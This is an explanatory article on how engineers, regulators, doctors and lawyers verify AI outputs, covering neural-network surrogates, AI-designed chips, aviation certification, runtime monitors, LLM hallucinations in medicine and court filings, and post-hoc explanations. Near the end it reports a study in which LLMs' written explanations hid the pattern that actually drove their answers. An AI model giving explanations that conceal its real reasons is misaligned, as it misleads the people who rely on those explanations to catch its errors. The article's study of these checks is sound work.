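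Retraining the operator to reduce errors in energy narrowed the ranges about tenfold. Forcing the original operator's predictions onto the patterns from the full solutions worked better, but the ranges were still between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance. All of these bounds were valid but too wide to use. But a wide bound does not prove that a network is bad. In another test, an operator worked on a coarser, uniform grid, and Dovelos found that the correct solution did no better than the operator when sampled on that grid.

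### What the guarantee depends on

The hypercircle theorem relies on the catheter problem being linear (doubling the voltage doubles the field everywhere) and steady (nothing changes over time). Dovelos expects similar certificates to work in three dimensions and for tissue whose conductivity rises with the field, but a car crash or turbulent flow would need different mathematics. All the results come from one researcher and one test problem.

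The bound applies to the written specification, which is about 220 lines of code stating the geometry, the conductivities and the boundary conditions. If someone enters the wrong conductivity for heart muscle, the checker will still give a guaranteed bound, but for a heart with that wrong conductivity. Dovelos's checker, solver and adapter also use the same rules to decide which grid points lie on a boundary, so a mistake in those rules would affect all three and could go unnoticed.

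Even a correct specification may not describe a patient. The estimates of the lethal threshold that Dovelos cites run from 270 to 500 volts per centimetre for the depth of a lesion and from 790 to 1,000 for its width. Given that uncertainty, a numerical error of a quarter of a millimetre may be unimportant. The Sleipner platform had problems of both kinds. A bound of this sort could in principle have shown that the computer analysis underestimated the shear forces, but not that the design code's formula overestimated the strength of the concrete.

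### Chips that nobody can explain

An engineer can also check a design by simulating it, building it and measuring the result, even if nobody understands why the design works. Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radars, are an example. Human designers usually assemble the chips' metal parts from textbook shapes. Algorithms can instead divide the area into small tiles and choose which ones to fill with metal, producing layouts that look like QR codes. An 18-by-18 grid has about 10⁹⁷ possible layouts, so the search often uses a neural surrogate, a network that predicts how a layout will behave. It can do this orders of magnitude faster than a full simulation, according to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026).

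Kaushik Sengupta, who leads a Princeton group working on AI-designed chips, said of its designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better", as quoted in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Toohey (2026) also reports that the chips outperform human designs, in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. A group at the University of Southern California has an algorithm that produces similar layouts in days instead of months, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026).

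Engineers can check the finished layout without trusting the algorithm that chose the tiles. The layout is a piece of metal with a known shape, and the laws of electromagnetism apply to it as they would to a textbook part. A simulation based on those laws can predict how it will respond at each frequency, and measurements on a prototype can then test the simulation. These checks are weaker than a certificate, because the simulation has numerical errors and the measurements cover only the conditions that someone tried, but they are also broader, because a measurement tests the physics as well as the arithmetic. A chip maker can afford to discard a bad prototype, unlike the builders of an offshore platform.

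Zhou and Sengupta (2026) point out in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that engineers have no established way to find out why one of these layouts fails. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 seven failing designs to diagnose and repair. It could change at most 12 tiles in each and had five simulations to test its ideas. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one design, Claude identified a block of metal that was connected only to ground and changed two tiles to join it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

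Claude's explanations were useful but not dependable. On a separate set of layouts, it predicted features about 16% too low in frequency, and its forecasts for the repairs were too optimistic at 80 gigahertz. Only two of the seven designs met their specifications after the first edit, before any simulation had tested Claude's changes. Zhou and Sengupta did not try random edits with the same number of simulations, so some of the success may be due to trial and error. But the simulations tested each repair whether or not Claude's explanation for it was right.

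### Why a diagnosis seldom has a certificate

Some medical outputs are easy to check. If software marks a fracture on an X-ray, the radiologist may see the break as soon as she looks there. She can't check a cancer score of 87 that way if the mammogram looks normal. Dovelos's checker can work because a specification defines a correct answer. Medicine has equations for the electric field around a catheter, but none that connect the grey levels of a mammogram to the presence of cancer. For some illnesses, such as sepsis, even the definition is unsettled.

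A doctor who wants to confirm a diagnosis usually needs a new fact about the patient, which no calculation on the existing data can supply. A biopsy can confirm a cancer without anyone trusting the network that flagged it, but it requires a needle and a pathologist, and the result may take days. A blood culture also takes time, and a doctor responding to a sepsis alert may have to start antibiotics before the result arrives. If the patient then recovers, the doctor may never learn whether the alert was right.

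Confirming that a disease is absent is harder still. The equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 proves that 252 and 198 have no common divisor larger than 18, but a biopsy tests only the tissue that the needle removes, so it can't show that the rest of the breast is free of cancer. If the software passes a woman's scan as clear, she probably won't have a biopsy at all. If it has missed a tumour, she and her doctor may not find out until the next screening or until she develops symptoms.

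## Setting limits on neural networks in aircraft

A neural network on board an aircraft may produce several outputs a second, and nobody can confirm each one before it takes effect. Regulators therefore want evidence about the whole program before it flies. They may require less evidence for software whose results somebody checks separately. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that a tool may not need separate approval if its users fully and independently verify its output. Certificates for individual results could meet that condition, but few cockpit programs can supply them. Test flights can't provide enough evidence for the most critical functions either, because demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take far too long.

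### How aviation assures ordinary software

Engineers give each program a design assurance level according to how much harm its failure could cause. Level A covers failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level D covers minor ones, such as a small increase in the crew's workload. The main software standard, DO-178C, sets how much evidence each level requires.

Suppose software must sound a warning if the landing gear is up below 800 feet. A programmer writes a few lines that read the gear sensor and compare the altitude with 800. Reviewers trace those lines to this requirement, so they can spot any line that serves no requirement. Testers try altitudes on both sides of 800 feet and measure structural coverage, the share of the code their tests have run. If some code never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

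Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why the usual certification process for aircraft software doesn't work for neural networks. Engineers can still write a requirement for the network as a whole, such as a maximum error, but they can't trace it to individual weights. Test coverage also stops being a useful measure, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100%. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers before converting it for the smaller ones on an aircraft, which can subtly change its answers.

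### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification proves that every input in a stated region gives an output within stated bounds. Its best-known test case in aviation is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original system looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer might want to be sure that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Testing can't prove this, because there is always another distance or angle to try.

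A network with two neurons is enough to show how a proof works. Its input, *x*, can be any number from −1 to 1, and its output is *A* + *B*, where:

*A* = max(0, 2*x*)

*B* = max(0, 1 − *x*)

Neurons of this type, called ReLUs, replace negative totals with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 3. Each neuron can reach 2, so adding their separate maximums gives 4, which is too high to prove the limit. But *A* reaches 2 only at *x* = 1 and *B* only at *x* = −1, so the engineer considers two cases. If *x* is 0 or more, the output is 2*x* + 1 − *x* = 1 + *x*, which is at most 2. If *x* is negative, *A* is zero and the output is 1 − *x*, which is also at most 2. Together, the two calculations prove the limit for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

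Only *A* had to be split into cases here, because 1 − *x* is never negative. A network with 300 neurons that might all need splitting could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on such proofs. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to put off most of the splitting. The program searches for an input that would break the property. It temporarily lets a neuron's input and output be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits a neuron only when repairs are not enough, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that often no split is necessary. If the search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, the property holds. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. It proved some properties of the ACAS Xu networks and found inputs that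 broke others.

Newer tools often avoid splitting cases by putting a straight line above or below each neuron's curve. Between −1 and 1, *A* never rises above the line *x* + 1. The output is therefore at most (*x* + 1) + (1 − *x*) = 2, which proves the limit in one step. α,β-CROWN passes such lines through the whole network and splits cases only where the resulting bounds are too loose. It won the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

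The competition's problems ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A tool may prove something about a huge network if only a few pixels can change slightly, and run out of time on a small network if the inputs can vary widely. The tools can also be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues' rules gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input that caused it, which the organisers could check by running it through the network. A claimed proof is harder to check. Kaulen and colleagues still call verifying neural networks an open problem.

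### When the proven property is the wrong one

A correct proof is much stronger than a test result because it covers every input in a region. But it applies only to the region and property that somebody specified. A proof about aircraft straight ahead does not apply to one approaching from the side, and proving that the network always advises a turn doesn't show that it picks the right direction. Even if its advice is acceptable at every moment, the network could alternate between left and right until the aircraft had flown almost straight on. Some tools can analyse the network together with the vehicle it controls, which would expose that fault, but the result then depends on how well the equations describe the vehicle's motion.

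Images are harder to specify than distances and angles. An engineer can write "another aircraft within two kilometres" as a limit on one number, but nobody can write down the set of pixel values that make up every image of a wet runway at dusk. Researchers usually settle for proving local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one image stays the same when each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. This rules out some strange failures on nearly identical images. It doesn't show that the original answer was right, or that the network will recognise the same runway in fog, which changes the pixels far more.

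### Stating where the network may operate

Developers can also restrict a network to certain conditions. The operating domain is a written list of these conditions, which for a landing system might include ranges of aircraft weight, speed, runway length and temperature. The developers then have to show that their data cover the domain, that the labels are correct, and that the network performs well on separate test data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new cases from the domain.

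A data set needs to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. It might contain landings at every temperature from 0 to 40°C and on every length of runway, but none on a short runway on a hot day, when thin air makes the aircraft touch down faster and need more room. Developers can look for such gaps if the network has only a few numerical inputs. With a camera, the relevant conditions might include low sun, worn paint, puddles and dirt on the lens, and developers won't find gaps involving a condition they didn't think to list.

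At best, this evidence supports a statistical claim about a network's performance across the domain. If one landing in 500 involves both an icy runway and a tailwind, a network could be wrong on every such landing and still have an error rate of only 0.2%. Formal verification could rule that out for numerical inputs, if developers have specified the correct property to prove. For camera images, developers depend much more on having collected the right examples. The evidence also stops applying when the aircraft leaves the domain, so a person or a system has to detect when that happens.

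### Handing over to a simple backup

Engineers can allow for a network's mistakes by adding a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the network or the aircraft during operation. If either is about to cross a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler program that engineers have certified in the ordinary way. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examines this approach, known as run-time assurance, for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

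Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres per second, and the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 metres. If the monitor needs half a second to detect an obstacle and switch to the backup, the aircraft covers another 5 metres, so the monitor has to start responding while the obstacle is at least 30 metres away. If the distance sensor and brakes are reliable, engineers can show, without knowing how the network steers, that the aircraft will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The guarantee fails if the sensor misses the obstacle or the surface is too icy for the assumed braking.

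This monitor checks a physical distance, but other monitors have to judge whether the network is in familiar conditions. If the input is numerical, they can compare each value with the limits of the operating domain. A monitor that has to recognise unfamiliar camera images is often a learned model itself, and it may fail on the same images that confuse the network.

If a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and a monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the pair would seem to fail once in a million hours. Multiplying the rates this way can support a very low failure rate without testing the whole system for a million hours, but it assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the cause of the errors. If fog causes all the errors and also makes the monitor miss half of them, the pair will fail once in 2,000 hours.

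A monitor that is too cautious can also disrupt a flight by triggering frequent handovers. And some functions have no simple backup. If a camera system misses a small aircraft nearby, a monitor may have no output to check, and a conventional program may have no other way to find the aircraft.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA has moved furthest towards general rules. It sorts AI systems by the role people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A system that only gives advice could still need a high assurance level if following bad advice would be disastrous.

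In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new draft of its guidance, which for the first time covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA has been more cautious about critical systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it planned at first to accept no learned components at assurance levels A or B, and at other levels to accept only networks whose training had finished before use.

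The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency plans to keep existing methods wherever they work and to start with low-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. Initial approvals are to cover only learned systems.

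Manufacturers want a common standard so they don't have to certify everything twice. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing one, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. They also report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This is a strong objection, because good records of the data and training do not show what the network has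 learned.

### What regulators have approved

At least one system that uses neural networks has passed certification for an airliner. In December 2025 Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, announced special rules for AI in aircraft when it approved a runway warning system from the manufacturer Embraer. The system alerts pilots if the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Its neural networks are small and have fixed weights, and it can't operate the controls. ANAC classes it as Level 1 but does not state its design assurance level. EASA has since approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliner, as AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reports.

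The American example is at level D. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, developed a small network that suggests fuel-efficient or otherwise favourable cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. Collins chose the function partly because a mistake would do little harm. The FAA formally agreed what evidence would show that the network met the agency's rules, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins. The agreement settles how to seek approval but does not approve a product.

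The Collins network replaces a slower algorithm and the ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, so engineers can check the networks' answers against the algorithm or table, as they can with a surrogate. They have no such reference for a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped to have such a system certified by early 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway warnings to come first, followed by traffic detection.

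## Checking answers and documents written by AI

A large language model (LLM) can cite studies or court cases and write out an argument, so its user has more to check than the user of a camera system that looks for other aircraft and gives no reasons for its output. The danger is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, usually in the same fluent style as the true statements around it.

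In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Ashoo (2026) divides checking a model's medical answer into three steps. The doctor checks whether the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, whether the model interpreted them correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence for this patient.

### One answer, three steps

Suppose a doctor asks an LLM whether to add a new drug for an 81-year-old woman with heart failure and advanced kidney disease. The LLM recommends the drug and cites two trials. It writes that the drug cut hospital admissions by 25% in the larger trial.

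The first step takes a few minutes. The doctor searches for the trial, finds it and sees the 25% in the summary.

For the second step she has to read the paper. Admissions fell from 12% of patients a year to 9%, so the 25% reduction is correct, but only three fewer patients in 100 were admitted each year. The researchers also excluded anyone with advanced kidney disease. The LLM quoted the result accurately but applied it to a kind of patient who wasn't in the trial. A doctor needs time and some training in research methods to notice this.

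The third step is harder still. Even if both trials had included patients like this one, the answer might omit a third trial that found no benefit, or fail to account for the drug lowering blood pressure in a woman who has already fallen twice. Finding such gaps means redoing most of the research, as does finding a precedent missing from a legal draft. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a test of 142 trainee general practitioners, included a class of hallucination in which the explanation is correct and the answer is wrong. Such an answer could pass the first two steps. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how often doctors catch a faulty conclusion when every citation is accurate.

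### How many errors reviewers catch

Doctors miss many simpler kinds of error too. Ashoo reports on a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o for simulated patients. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when a mistake would have had worse consequences. Experienced doctors with real patients might do better, though trials of deliberately wrong AI advice give some reason to doubt it.

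Suppose 10% of answers contain an error and reviewers catch 15.8% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch about 16 of those and miss about 84. If they reject no correct answers, they approve about 984 answers, of which 8.6% are wrong, compared with 10% before review.

An error rate of 10% is realistic for some recent chatbots. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* found hallucinations in 9% of answers about heart failure (40 of 432). The rate ranged from 6% for DeepSeek to 15% for Perplexity, which searches the web.

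GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. According to ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?*, hallucinations on one set of medical questions fell from 15.8% with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5 in its slower mode. If reviewers caught 15.8% of GPT-5's errors (the clinicians' catch rate, which happens to match GPT-4o's hallucination rate), 1.3% of answers would still be wrong. Better models can therefore reduce errors far more than this kind of review can. But a lower error rate doesn't show that clinicians would catch a larger share of the remaining errors, which may be less obvious.

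### Correct answers without evidence

Ashoo also cites a 2026 study in which the source documents supported only 60% to 65% of AI-generated medical assessments. The models assessed published research, not patients. In the study, *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, to judge whether flaws in 97 clinical trials could have biased the results. Human reviewers had already rated the same trials. For each answer, a search program selected the five passages of the trial report that best matched the answer's wording, and GPT-5 decided whether those passages supported the answer.

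GPT-5's ratings of overall risk of bias always matched the human ratings on a two-category scale, but the passages supported only about 63% of GPT-5's ratings. A model can infer or guess the right rating, but a reader who checks the trial report may find nothing that confirms it.

The figure does not mean that more than a third of the answers were false. Support rose steadily as Liang and colleagues increased the number of passages from one to three to five, so the search program probably missed some passages that supported the answers. The result also depended on which model judged the answers. GPT-3.5 found less support than GPT-5 on most topics and more often declared an answer out of scope. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model tested, and by late 2026 doctors could use models more than a year newer.

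A false reference is at least a warning sign. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 questions from an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. The model answered 78% correctly, better than the average final-year trainee. The researchers then checked the references in 88 of its answers.

| | References accurate | References invented or misrepresented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37 | 7 | 44 |
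| Wrong answers | 22 | 22 | 44 |

Someone who rejected every answer with a bad reference would have caught half of the wrong answers and thrown out 16% of the correct ones. The other wrong answers had accurate references, so they would have passed this first step.

### Errors in clinical notes

Many doctors now use LLMs to write up consultations from recordings. Checking these notes should be easier, because there is only one source to check against and the doctor was in the room. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had an LLM write 450 notes from transcripts of mock general-practice consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

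Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) had no basis in the transcript, and 84 of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The notes also left out 1,712 relevant sentences from the transcripts, 3.45% of the total, and 286 of these omissions could have changed diagnosis or treatment. On average, there was about one serious hallucination for every five notes and about two serious omissions for every three notes. Omissions are also harder to spot, because a doctor reading a smooth note has to remember what the patient said to notice that something is missing.

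Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors' own notes contain at least one error and four omissions each, compared with about 0.4 and 3.8 in the AI-written notes they studied, though the studies may not have counted in the same way. The AI's error rate depended heavily on how it was prompted. With one set of instructions, 25 notes contained four serious hallucinations. The number of serious hallucinations rose to 25 when the researchers had the model list the facts before writing the note, a step meant to help. A hospital therefore needs error rates for the exact product and settings it uses.

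### When checking takes longer than it saves

An LLM saves time only if asking the question, reading and checking the answer, and redoing the work after a bad answer take less time than working without it. Suppose the doctor with the heart failure patient would need 40 minutes to research the question herself. Asking the LLM and reading its answer take 3 minutes, and the three steps take 5, 15 and 30 minutes.

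| Checks done | Total time | Saved or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sources exist | 8 minutes | 32 saved |
| And the model read them correctly | 23 minutes | 17 saved |
| And the conclusion follows for this patient | 53 minutes | 13 lost |

If one answer in ten is wrong and the doctor has to start again, that adds another 4 minutes on average. The times are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever the last step means repeating the research. Ashoo asks why a doctor in that position would use AI at all. A good reason is that it may suggest a diagnosis or a study she would have missed, which can be worth 13 minutes.

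The balance is better for work that is slow to produce and quick to check. A doctor may need ten minutes to write a referral letter about a patient she knows well, but only two to read a draft. Skipping the third step is also reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. The balance is poor for a high-stakes question outside the doctor's expertise, because she can't judge the conclusion without doing the research she hoped to avoid.

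### False citations in court

The first step in checking is much easier for lawyers. Every published court decision has a citation, which a lawyer can look up in a minute or two. False citations still reach the courts, which suggests that many people skip even this quick check.

In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they later made misleading statements to the court.

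Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material hallucinated by AI. It held 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the people in the database were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

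The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because he has evidently gone on finding older cases, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably rise too. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025. It also can't show how many false citations nobody noticed, or how many filings used AI without any trouble.

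Sanctions vary widely. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Many of the others were warnings. Among lawyers who had to pay, the median was $3,000 and the largest sum was $110,204, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky in Oregon. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers in Lnu v. Blanche from practising before it for six months, and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their brief. A federal judge in New York ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

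In a recent murder appeal in New Mexico, the defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He had given ChatGPT a transcript of the trial and expected "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In September 2026 the state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt. He could have checked the summary against the transcript, but that takes a long time when the trial is long.

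Legal errors at the second step involve real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. The corrected version dropped the quotation marks around the invented quotations but still described the cases wrongly. A citation search would not have revealed these errors, because the cases exist, and only someone who reads a decision can tell whether it supports the argument.

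At the third step, Hicks points to tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made concessions their client did not need to make, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer has to know the case to catch these errors, just as a doctor had to know about the patient's falls to check the heart failure answer.

### Tools that make checking cheaper

The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, has a free program that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. This removes most of the work of the first step. Because the program only looks up citations, persuasive wording can't make it accept an invented case, though it may flag a real one that is missing from its records.

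Other tools try to prevent the error by having the LLM retrieve documents before it answers. This helps, but the LLM can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools that use retrieval. Those tools have probably improved since, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had relied on one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel.

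AVA, an assistant built on more than 4,000 World Bank reports, links each statement to the page that should support it. If the reports don't contain an answer, it declines to give one and explains why. The links shorten the first step, finding the right passage, and give the second a starting point. Declining to answer can make all three steps unnecessary, if the system declines in the right cases. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, followed more than 2,200 users over five months and found that sustained use was associated with saving 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week. The users, who were policy and development professionals, estimated the savings themselves, and those who found AVA useful were more likely to keep using it. The time savings are also not evidence that users caught the errors.

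A more ambitious approach is to have another AI do part of the second and third steps. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) presents GLEAN, a checker for AI agents that diagnose patients by ordering one examination after another. GLEAN finds the clinical guidelines for the agent's diagnosis, and a second LLM then estimates the probability that each of the agent's steps fits them.

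GLEAN turns each probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the step fits to the chance that it doesn't. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 become 1.4, 0 and 2.2, so a step with a probability of 0.5 adds nothing to the total. GLEAN adds up the log-odds, giving less weight to early steps, and uses past cases with known answers to convert the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right. In one example, a patient's history fitted acute diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, but the physical examination didn't, and GLEAN's confidence dropped to 50%. Blood tests and a scan then raised it again. When the result is uncertain, GLEAN checks more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with alternatives.

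On hospital records covering three diseases, GLEAN's AUROC was above 0.94, so it was good at ranking correct diagnoses above incorrect ones. Using it to choose among several attempts at each diagnosis raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%, so more than one in five were still wrong. When the second LLM relied on its own knowledge instead of the guidelines, its scores did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses. But a patient with an unusual form of a disease may not fit the guidelines even when the diagnosis is right.

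### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

Many users check one LLM's answer by asking another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a doctor accepts an answer only when they agree.

| Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats | Both right | Both wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong |
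|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 81% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 5% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

When two AI models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are wrong 1.2% of the time. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the rate is 5.6%, yet the models look more convincing because they agree more often. A runtime monitor on an aircraft has the same weakness when fog causes errors in both the monitor and the neural network it checks.

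LLMs are likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. If hundreds of web pages repeat an outdated dose, several models may learn it. Asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer is an even weaker check than comparing several models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a mistake a model learned consistently in training will turn up in every sample. They add that LLMs used as judges tend to favour their own output. This may be a problem in Liang and colleagues' study, where GPT-5 judged GPT-5.

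A checker is more useful if it has information that the first model lacked, such as a guideline, a court database or a new blood test. For example, a court case that the first model invented will be missing from the court's records, however many models accept it. A hospital that still wants to use a second LLM as the checker can run both models on a few hundred past patient cases with known answers and count how often the second model approves the first one's mistakes.

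## Whether explanations help professionals spot errors

A doctor who can't check an output independently might judge it by the reasons that come with it. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An opaque system doesn't produce readable reasons, so developers usually add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output made afterward that may not match what the model did.

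### How developers produce explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses a stage partway through the network where the image has become a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some learned pattern. For a chest X-ray, it calculates how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It multiplies each grid by its result, adds the grids together and stretches the positive part of the total over the X-ray. The map shows where the influential patterns were but not what they were, so a bright patch on a lung could mean infected tissue or a wire lying across it. Some other methods produce maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random ones, and several methods still produced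 much the same maps, though Grad-CAM's changed.

Feature scores do a similar job for lists of numbers such as blood results. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of sepsis for an average patient and 40% for this patient. Her age alone would raise the estimate from 10% to 16%, and her lactate result alone would raise it to 20%. If the software adds age first, age contributes 6 points and lactate the remaining 24. If it adds lactate first, lactate contributes 10 and age 20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age scores 13 and lactate 17, which add up to the 30-point difference between her risk and the average patient's.

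The separate scores for age and lactate do not show that the two matter mostly in combination. The software usually calculates the risk "without lactate" by filling in lactate values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real person has. A doctor may also assume that a factor with a high score causes the illness. In version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, for example, a high score for antibiotic orders would have meant only that a doctor already suspected an infection.

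Software can also show similar past cases. It compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for stored images and displays the closest matches. The doctor can't tell whether the network matched the images on the shape of a mole or on the lighting. In one large skin study, the software displayed only images with the same diagnosis as the prediction, so if the network mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the doctor would see only melanomas.

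Written explanations from an LLM are the easiest to read, but they may not show how an answer was reached. In the same skin study, one network made the prediction and a separate LLM, GPT-4V, wrote the justification, so the text could not be a record of how the first network worked. An LLM that explains its own answer may also leave out what produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave LLMs sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

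An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have tested this by giving some people advice with an explanation and others the same kind of advice without one.

### Heat maps and feature scores

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the best-known early test, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with AI.

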